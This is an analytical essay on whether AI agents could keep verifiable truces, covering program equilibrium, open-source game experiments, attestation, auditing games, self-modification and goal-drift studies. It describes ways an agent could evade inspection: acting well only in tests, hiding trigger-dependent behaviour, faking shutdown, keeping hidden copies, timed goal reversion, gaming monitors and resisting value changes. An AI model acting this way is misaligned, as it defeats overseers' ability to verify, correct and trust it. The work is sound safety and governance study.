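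Programs may help more with hidden strength, the other kind of private information in Fearon's account of war. A state often keeps its capabilities secret because revealing them would help an enemy that attacked anyway. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* analyses programs that disclose private facts only to a rival whose program commits to disclose its own and to keep the agreement. In theory, such programs can sustain every efficient outcome that leaves each party better off than it would be without a deal. The paper assumes that the parties can prove what they disclose.

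All these results are about verifiable conduct, not verifiable goals. An owner who wants conquest could submit the same FairBot as one who wants peace.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the program is in control. The theorems cover a single decision, but a truce involves a long series of them. If the inspected program makes all of those decisions, the hazard from deliberate betrayal falls to zero. The remaining hazard is the chance per year that the owner replaces the program, or that the code on display was never the code in use. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, stress that real commitment devices need assurance of integrity, through either cryptographic proof or monitoring and penalties. They consider penalties a poor safeguard where a breach could bring an extreme payoff, as a surprise attack could.

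### When each side sees only part of the code

A rival is more likely to have partial information about an agent than complete access to its code. It may have tested the agent from outside, or know which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a signal in place of the rival's code. The signal assigns a probability to each program the rival might have submitted.

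They varied two quantities, transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the rival's program that the signal removes, from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (identifies the program exactly). Caution is the minimum probability of cooperation a program requires before it holds fire. With caution of 0.8, it holds fire only if the signal implies at least an 80% chance that the rival's program is one it would cooperate with.

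The experiment used eight formal programs, including one that always attacks, one that always holds fire, a tit-for-tat program, FairBot with a limit and FairBot's reverse. Each side scored 2 if both held fire and 0 if both attacked, while a lone attacker scored 3 and its victim lost 1. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, and simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common.

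With full transparency, some equilibria were entirely peaceful, some were entirely violent, and one was in between, with both sides holding fire in 11 of 18 encounters. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Full peace required FairBot, which each side used at least a ninth of the time in every fully peaceful equilibrium. Programs that always hold fire can also be part of a peaceful equilibrium, but others attack them if there are too few FairBots.

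With partial transparency, cooperation did not rise gradually. At a caution of 0.8 and transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual attack. At 0.48, a fully peaceful equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold depended heavily on caution:

| Caution | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 if signals reflect behaviour, 0.07 if they reflect the text of the code |
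| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 for both kinds of signal |

The programs in the top row have low caution and need only a little information about each other to cooperate. But they can be wrong about a rival, so they lose FairBot's protection against exploitation. Parties would presumably be most cautious where a mistake could destroy them, and in the model the most cautious programs need nearly complete transparency to cooperate.

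The exact thresholds matter less than the pattern, because they would change with other programs or payoffs. They also depend on an assumption about how the pairings with unknown outcomes would turn out. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers the case where each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. Partial transparency then achieves nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual attack. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of tests from outside. If a program can tell a test from a real encounter, its owner can make it behave perfectly in every test and attack in real encounters. To support a truce, inspection has to cover the decision to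 break it. An inspector who has read 99% of an agent's code has gained little if the remaining 1% decides whether to attack.

### What happens when agents exchange code in practice

Early attempts to build such agents went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which people submitted programs that could read one another's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. They came out on top because the programs that tried to analyse code did so poorly.

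Language models have made reading code much easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave a range of models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep the models from just recognising famous names, the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

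OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct on the disguised code and 84.2% on the harder version. Some smaller models answered fewer than half correctly when they had to reply at once, but got around 75% or 80% right when told to reason step by step. All the models were less accurate at predicting strategies that use chance.

These models are now old and newer ones would probably score higher, but the task was much easier than checking a truce. The models only had to say how a short program treats a harmless opponent for ten rounds, and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. A 12% error rate would be alarming in a verifier, since one wrong answer could lead an agent to hold fire against an attacker or attack a friend.

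Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language-model agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents ran on Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K2, but their instructions differed. Selfish agents were to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead opponents through their code. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one of its own, which played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game used here. The programs could also read each other's current code.

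Another language model, GPT-4o, classified what they wrote:

- **Cooperative agents** mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. They rarely tried to exploit anyone.
- **Selfish agents** mixed defence and exploitation, depending on the opponent.
- **Deceptive agents** made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent, with any frequency.

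The deceptive agents did not score substantially better than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these scores to simulate evolution, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. But in a second game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, selfish agents drove out both other types.

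The agents' programs also inspected their opponents' code less and less after the first stage. They relied instead on simple rules based on past moves, such as variants of tit-for-tat, which worked nearly as well as anything else. This is the reciprocity that Fortna finds behind lasting ceasefires between states. It works if an agent can survive losing a round and retaliate in the next, so the experiment offers little evidence about truces that a single attack could end. The experiment also did not test the stronger guarantees that FairBot offers, because the agents never tried to prove anything about each other's programs.

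In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short text in plain English rather than code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of money equally with the other or takes it all. Given both texts, a language model outputs the choice that the dictator's strategy implies. Nine strategies played one another in both roles. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, won with a score of 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. For each of these two unconditional strategies, a conditional strategy did at least as well against every opponent in the tournament and better against some.

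The scores depend on which nine strategies Glass chose to include, and the language model carried out every decision, so no player could break its word. But the game has two of the same problems as formal programs. If everyone always takes, no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. And when two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their texts, since each does whatever the other would do. FairBot resolves this case through Löb's theorem. In Glass's game, the language model acting as judge chose to share, and Glass attributes that result to the judge rather than to the strategies.

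Two rivals in a real truce would each use their own judge. Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions, and all three models agreed on 76. They disagreed on five borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as rewarding exploiters and so deserves punishment. Human states argue in a similar way about who broke a ceasefire first, and AI agents with plain-language strategies could still have some of the same disputes.

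## What can be checked in a real AI system

The theorems about program equilibrium assume that each side can see the program that will decide whether to attack. With a real AI system, a rival would have to verify that the disclosed system is the one in control and that nothing else can act in its place. It would also have to predict what the system's weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine its behaviour) will make it do, including in situations nobody has tested. Engineers can already check fairly well which program is running on a given machine, but predicting what a large neural network will do is much harder.

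### Whether the disclosed system is in control

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a company that sells access to language models advertises one model and serves another, such as a smaller or modified version. In a truce, the agent shown to the other side might similarly be peaceful while a different one controlled the weapons.

The best available tool is remote attestation. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a secret key. A verifier elsewhere compares it with the fingerprint of the program it inspected. As *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains, a match proves that the expected program is running, even though the verifier can't examine the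 machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using this method to confirm that the model in use is the one a country evaluated.

Some current limits look temporary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attestation on AI chips does not yet cover work spread over several chips, though the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA, the main maker of these chips, has suggested that it will add multi-chip attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers NVIDIA's attestation to customers through the vendor's interface. They could presumably offer it if customers demanded it.

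Physical security is a more serious problem. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip designers have moved towards trusted environments that run fast but give up resistance to physical attack. This may be acceptable when a cloud company guards the chips and its customers trust it, but in a truce the chips being checked are in the rival's own building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

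Without trusted hardware, a verifier can only send questions to the system and compare the answers with those of the disclosed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that these checks are often not very robust, because models with similar designs or training can behave almost identically.

### Systems and arrangements outside the inspection

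Even perfect attestation covers only the machine that produces it, and a copy of the agent could be running in another country under different instructions. Leskelä also worries that an agent could secretly change its environment before opening itself to inspection. It might build a simple device that attacks in a year's time, then delete its own record of building it. An inspector would then find only peaceful intentions in the agent. Leskelä thinks requiring an agent to hide no relevant facts would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

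*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could attest to how a model was trained, including how much computing power and data were used. It also warns that a race between governments might continue in secret.

Arms control between the world wars gives some idea of what a rival can monitor from outside. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the great powers agreed to limit large warships without providing for inspectors, because these ships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

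A data centre large enough to train a leading AI system is hard to hide, much like a warship. But the trained system's weights fit on a few disks, and a copy could run on chips that do civilian work the rest of the time. A ban on training new systems would therefore probably be easier to verify than a promise that no hidden copy of an old one exists.

### What the weights will make a system do

A verifier that has the right weights and knows that nothing else controls the system still has to work out what billions of numbers will make it do. Researchers test this ability with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Three of four teams succeeded in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data,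 and that the team without them failed. A rival in a truce would therefore want access to samples of the training data as well.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the game into a benchmark. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

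The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied prompts. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These detection rates are too low to reassure a suspicious rival. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems hide a plan to attack, and that audits never flag a safe one. An audit that finds 58% of the plans misses 42 of them, so 42 of the 942 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22.2% of the plans, about 8% of the systems that pass are dangerous. A clean audit therefore lowers the verifier's estimate of the risk only from 10% to 4.5% in the first case and 8% in the second.

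Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and its result bears most directly on the claim that AI agents can be read. Tools that used the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent prompts, though they helped in some cases. With one group of models that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator noticed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It noticed the bias in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that people can label, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

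Another internal method, which shifted a model's activity towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models treated this way often admitted to faults they did not have, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads. False confessions like these could harm a truce more than an undetected secret would.

A stronger investigator would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now a year old. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that the hidden behaviours they studied came from narrow, deliberate training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerged more diffusely. At present, inspecting the internals of a rival's AI system seems to reveal little more than talking to it.

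### Situations nobody has tested

Some of the *AuditBench* models showed their hidden behaviour only in certain situations. One gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, because it first had to think of posing as one of those researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

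A truce depends most on how an agent behaves when it has a real chance to win. An inspector can describe such a chance to an agent, but can hardly stage one that a capable agent would believe. Developers can also hide behaviour in a model so that inspection misses it.

A long record of good conduct is also weak evidence of how an agent will act when the stakes are higher. Leskelä observes that where the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, an agent has fewer future dealings to protect, particularly if it could wipe out its rivals. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve security and model authenticity, because the science of evaluating models is still at an early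 stage.

### Could agents make themselves readable?

Leskelä suspects that systems produced by large-scale training may be no more readable to each other than humans are, but she also considers how this could change. Agents more intelligent than humans might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and redesign themselves to be compact and clear. They would have a motive to do so, since an agent that others can read can make more deals. She therefore suggests that early AI systems might be bad at making credible commitments, despite being superhuman in other ways, and that their successors might become good at it.

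Making an AI system's design readable would help only if the system could compete with less readable ones. Leskelä notes that designing for readability tends to limit what else a system can do. She considers building an agent from separate modules that others could inspect one at a time, but doubts this would work, because an agent could use individually trustworthy modules in underhand ways. A more capable agent might also hide its intentions from a less capable inspector.

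Peace between states is most fragile just after the fighting ends. If Leskelä is right, the earliest truces between AI agents would have to survive that period while the agents were still opaque.

She considers several other ways to make a commitment credible without reading the whole agent:

- **Trust networks.** A and C cannot read each other, but both trust B, perhaps because A and B share components and B and C share a history. B can then vouch for each to the other. Agents could extend such chains, though their reach depends on which agents happen to trust each other to begin with.
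- **Automatic devices.** A simple mechanism can be easy to check, but it copes badly with events that its designers did not foresee, and the agent that installed it may have arranged a way round it.
- **Delegates.** An agent could appoint another agent with different incentives and let the rival watch its training. The delegate would still need enough general competence to enforce the deal, which would make it hard to read in turn.

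### What inspection gives away

Inspectors can see too much as well as too little. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to attack.

In their model, the two sides can fail to reach a deal only because inspection would give the inspector a military advantage. Without that advantage, they could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected side could open up until cheating was sure to fail.

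Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 0.5 a month, has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, and gains its owner 20 if it does. The deal is worth 5 to the owner, who loses it if the programme succeeds or an inspector finds it. Let τ be the chance that inspectors detect the programme in a given month. Ignoring the fact that later gains count for slightly less, cheating does not pay if

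$$(0.1 + 0.9\tau) \times 5 \ge 0.1 \times 20 - 0.5$$

This requires τ to be at least 22%. If inspections thorough enough to achieve a τ of 15% already reveal how to win a war, no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, so there will be no deal.

Iraq faced this problem before the 2003 war. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein had good reason to obstruct them, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the office that both concealed weapons programmes and ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

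An AI agent could be in a worse position than Iraq. A rival that reads the agent's weights may find inputs that make it fail, and can keep a copy of the entire system. An agent that refuses inspection for these reasons would look much like one planning an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed a sensor at a single factory, which would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides found the arrangement good enough.

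Trusted hardware could play the same role for AI. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), it can let a verifier run approved tests on a model without reading individual weights, and a digital signature confirms that the results came from the approved program. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Inspection this way reveals less about the model, but the verifier can run only tests that both sides have approved, and those tests cannot yet reliably find hidden aims.

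Stable goals might also remove one reason rivals agree to inspection. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A rival with permanently fixed goals would not give them this reason to take the risk.

### False alarms

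Verification can also break a truce that both sides are keeping. Suppose an agent checks its rival once a month and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a breach. Ten years contain 120 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

An agent that attacks whenever it lacks proof of good conduct, as FairBot does when its search for a proof fails, would therefore have about a 70% chance of breaking a sound truce within ten years, or about 11% a year. If both sides run such checks, the ten-year risk rises to 91%. Keeping the risk from one side's checks to 1% a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 1,200.

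The agent could be more tolerant and act only after two failed checks in a row. The cost is that a real cheat has more time. Suppose a rival needs three months to prepare an attack and faces one check in each:

| Rule | False alarm within ten years | Attack prepared unnoticed, if each check detects it 90% of the time | The same, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one failed check | 70% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
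| Act on two in a row | 1.2% | 11% | 62.5% |

Tolerance may be worth the risk if checks are accurate, depending on how bad a surprise attack would be. But a tolerant agent misses most attacks if its checks detect only half of all preparations, and the *AuditBench* results are closer to this case.

The table assumes that errors are independent, so a second false alarm is as unlikely as the first. But real errors often have a lasting cause. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests of a model's identity compare it with a single reference configuration. If an honest provider changes how it runs the model, the test may wrongly report a different model, and would presumably do so again the next month, so waiting for a second failure would not help. The parties could announce such changes in advance and agree on a new reference, but a dishonest party could then use an announced update as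 cover for a forbidden one.

A closer inspection is usually a better response to a failed check than an attack, and joint commissions in ceasefire agreements work this way. But it requires a rival that will open up further when asked, which raises the security problem again. Coe and Vaynman add that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a party that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

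### A neutral arbitrator

If rivals cannot verify each other's intentions, perhaps a third system could. Leskelä considers an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the parties and probably no aims of its own. It would only judge whether each party means to keep its commitments, and would not punish anyone. Several agents would build it together, so that none of them could secretly bias it.

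In principle, the arbitrator could also keep inspection from revealing too much, since it could see everything and report only whether a party was complying. Coe and Vaynman discuss the same idea for states and find that it works only if both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and secure. The inspectors in Iraq worked for a UN commission, but Saddam had reason to think that what they saw would reach Washington. An AI arbitrator would be an extremely attractive target because it would hold every party's weaknesses in one place.

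It is also unclear how much cleverer the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä points out that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict what the animal will do next. Humans still mostly don't understand even the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons. She expects that an arbitrator would have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an agent's origins, history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

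The arbitrator would also be expensive. It must keep growing to stay ahead of agents that keep improving, and at some point it may cost more than the truce is worth. Leskelä answers that the parties may need it only until they have made their most valuable commitments and settled into cooperation. This is optimistic for a truce, because each new weapon or improved system would give the parties a reason to check again.

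The parties would also have to trust an arbitrator they cannot read, because it is designed to be more complex than any of them. Building it together would give them some assurance about what went into it. But an arbitrator with that much computing power might be able to defeat them all, and they would be relying on it to have no ambitions of its own.

### A system built by both sides

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests a more radical solution, which is for AIs to merge. Companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai thinks merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

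In a simple version, the new system has a utility function that combines the old ones:

$$U = wU_A + (1 - w)U_B$$

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to A's goals. The two sides bargain over w and agree on a design. They then build the new system from scratch, with each side watching every step. Finally, they transfer their resources to it and shut themselves down.

Supervised construction is appealing because neither party has to understand the other. A's old network can remain opaque if it is about to be switched off. Each party also gets the complete training data, which mattered a great deal in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

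The transfer is the dangerous part, because a party that only pretends to shut down could seize everything. The parties could reduce this risk by moving perhaps 1% of their resources at a time, so that cheating at any one step would gain little. But neither could be sure that the other had not kept a hidden copy or reserve. And if the new system is itself a large trained network, both sides could watch its entire training and still not know how it will act in a crisis.

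A full merger would also leave no two rivals to keep a truce. Humans could not join one in the same way, and an agent that cares about its own survival might refuse. The parties could instead build a joint system for a narrower job, such as controlling launches of certain weapons under rules that both have read. That system could be small enough to check thoroughly. Each side would still need a way to know that the other had no weapons outside the joint system's control.

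## Whether one system's goals stay fixed as it learns and modifies itself

Even a perfect inspection shows only what an agent's goals are at the time. The claim's third premise is that those goals will stay the same for years as the agent learns new facts, gains new abilities and perhaps rewrites parts of its own code. If its goals drift, the truce is at risk even though the same system is still in charge.

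### Why an agent would protect its goals

The best-known argument that an AI system's goals will stay stable is in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro expects almost all advanced goal-seeking systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom makes the argument in terms of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them.

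Suppose an agent wants to prove as many theorems as possible, and someone offers to make it want to paint pictures instead. The agent refuses because it judges the offer by its current goal, and accepting would lead to a future with few theorems. It would rate a life of painting highly after the change, but it has to decide before the change.

This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goal. An agent that only wanted a high score, whatever the score measured, would do best to give itself a trivially easy goal. Omohundro expects most systems to guard against this too, by protecting the way they measure utility.

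The argument also covers only final goals. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn. If keeping a truce is only a subgoal, the agent will drop it when it finds a better way to reach its final goals. Goal preservation therefore protects a truce directly only if honouring the truce is itself a final goal.

### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

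Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions, and Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might do so. The most important for truces is when an agent needs to win others' trust. The AGI in the game with Alice had the same reason to rewrite its utility function. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify this, and that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals with one another by doing so.

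Suppose an agent, judging by its present goal, expects a value of 40 from continued war, 60 from a truce that both sides keep, and 70 from signing a truce and breaking it at a good moment. A rival that can read the agent's goals will refuse a truce if the agent plans to break it, so the agent can get only 40 or 60. It does best if it adopts keeping the truce as a final goal. If its goals could never change, it would get only 40.

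Once an agent's goals have been rewritten so that it counts a breach of the truce as a loss, the argument for goal preservation favours the truce, because undoing the change would make a breach more likely.

The rewrite is the weak point because, until it happens, the agent still has its old goal, and by that goal the best plan is to change now and change back later. The agent could set a timer that restores the old goal in ten years, much like the delayed weapon that worries Leskelä. The rival therefore has to check both the new goal and everything that could modify the agent afterwards. Auditors are not yet good at this kind of work and still miss many hidden behaviours in language models.

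Another of Bostrom's exceptions could weaken a truce. An agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of memory or computation and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. A truce may depend on a rule that would look like a waste of memory in ordinary years because it applies only in a rare crisis, such as a failure that leaves the rival defenceless for an hour.

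Bostrom also notes that an agent may change its goals because others have preferences about them, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Such changes could strengthen or weaken a truce, since a rival might demand a milder goal as a condition of peace and an ally might push for a more warlike one.

The parties could try to allow only the useful changes by requiring both sides to consent to any change in either side's goals. Each agent could still improve the rest of its code, but it would have to judge whether those improvements left its goals unchanged.

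### Approving a later version of oneself

An ideally careful agent would change its code only after proving that the change is safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes such a system, the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found an obstacle to this. They wanted to design a "tiling" agent, which would approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which would approve the next one, and so on. Suppose that each version acts only after proving that the action is safe. The obstacle then arises as follows:

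1. The present version reads the later version's code and confirms that it will take only actions it has proved safe.
2. To approve the later version, the present one has to conclude that those actions really are safe. It needs the general principle that if the later version can prove an action safe, the action is safe.
3. Both versions use the same axioms, so accepting this principle means trusting its own proofs before seeing them.
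4. Let p be the statement "launching the missiles is safe". The agent now accepts that if p is provable, p is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove p, whatever the missiles would actually do.

An agent that trusted its own axioms in this way could prove any action safe, so its proofs would be useless. Löb's theorem, which allows two FairBots to cooperate, here prevents an agent from approving a later version of itself that reasons exactly as it does.

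If the agent checked each of the later version's proofs itself, it would have to know in advance everything that version was going to do, and there would be little point in building a more capable one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Alternatively, the agent could approve a later version with slightly weaker axioms, since it can use strong axioms to prove that weaker ones are sound. But each rewrite would then reduce the agent's reasoning power, so an agent that started ten steps above the level it needed could approve only ten rewrites.

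An agent that trusts its later self without any reason fails in a different way, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose a truce obliges an agent to dismantle a weapon but sets no date. Each day the agent puts the job off because it trusts its later self to do it, and it never dismantles the weapon.

Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless chains of agents that approve one another without falling below a set level of reasoning power, but both are artificial. In one, with a natural choice of axioms, the agents come to believe that standard set theory contradicts itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

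Nik Weaver made the suggestion most useful for a truce in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He noted that the problem is much easier if the later agent may only think and not act, and that an agent could achieve something similar by restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. A party to a truce could freeze the code that decides whether to attack and improve everything else. But the frozen code would still rely on information about the world from the improved parts, so an error in that information could trigger an attack.

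According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. The paper concludes that such limits constrain self-improvement without ruling it out, and it replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period. An agent can also restrict itself to kinds of change it knows how to check.

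Truces don't need mathematical certainty, and human truces have never had it. What counts is the risk of each change and the number of changes. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the agent's goal, and the agent makes 100 rewrites a year, the chance that its goal changes within the year is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. That would be an alarming hazard for a truce, even though each rewrite looks very safe.

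### The same goal with a new meaning

Even if an agent never changes the text of its goal when it modifies itself, the goal's meaning could change, because the text relies on concepts that the agent keeps revising as it learns. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider this kind of drift especially hard to handle.

Suppose a truce forbids attacks on the rival's data centres, and twenty years later the rival runs on chips scattered through millions of household devices. An agent might disable a tenth of those chips and sincerely judge that, under its original goal, this was not an attack, but its rival would see a breach. Bostrom mentions that an agent might translate its goal into new terms when its picture of what exists changes. More than one translation may be reasonable, and an agent that stands to gain from one of them has a motive to prefer it.

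Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI system's values have a similar form, any new experience might shift them slightly, whereas a system with a separate, explicit utility function could learn new facts without changing its goal.

An agent's conduct can also get worse without any change in its goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* derives a result in which a system's true performance falls because the system is improving on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. Suppose designers train an agent to avoid everything an incident monitor counts as an attack. As the agent becomes more capable, it may find hostile acts that the monitor misses, and an inspector who compared its goal before and after would find no difference.

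### Drift in language models

Today's language models don't use proofs to approve changes to themselves, and they usually receive their tasks as written instructions. Researchers can therefore measure goal drift by giving a model a goal and checking whether the model keeps pursuing it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news stories contained arguments for a competing one, such as cutting carbon emissions, but no orders to switch. A score of 0 meant no drift and 1 meant the greatest possible.

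After 30 simulated quarters, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Someone who wanted an agent to break a truce could try the same approach and argue that a breach would save lives.

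In a harder test, the models had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed largely on goal after as many as 64 steps. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and it was at worst slightly lax about selling the shares it had bought earlier.

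All the models tended to drift more by failing to undo earlier actions than by taking wrong new ones. Similarly, an agent that mobilised forces during a crisis might stop adding to them afterwards but leave them in place, which its rival could find threatening.

Models seem to drift mainly because they imitate the behaviour they see in the record of the task so far. When Arike and colleagues replaced that record with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with nonsense replies instead, the models were more likely to go wrong the more replies there were. They regard this as only suggestive evidence, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

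*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation, with a more explicit instruction, to test newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps under pressure. But when the researchers had each model continue for 10 steps from a record in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift.

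Another of their tests resembles the start of a truce. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering mostly succeeded. An agent that has fought for months might similarly keep fighting after being ordered to stop.

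It is hard to tell in advance which models will drift. When Menon and colleagues gave models two contradictory orders, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were better than Qwen3-235B at following the one with higher authority, yet Qwen3-235B drifted in several of the other tests. A rival that relied on a short obedience test could easily choose a truce partner whose goals later drift.

These experiments used simple simulations and models that are now a year or more old. They also tested goals given in instructions, and goals built in by training may be more stable. Arike and colleagues point to work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values even though they weren't instructed to.

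Even a perfect score in such tests is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over years. If an agent shows no drift in 240 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/240, or 1.25% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that faced one such situation a day would have a 99% chance of drifting at least once within a year. The real rate may be far lower, but showing this would take much longer tests.

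### Resets, supervisors and votes

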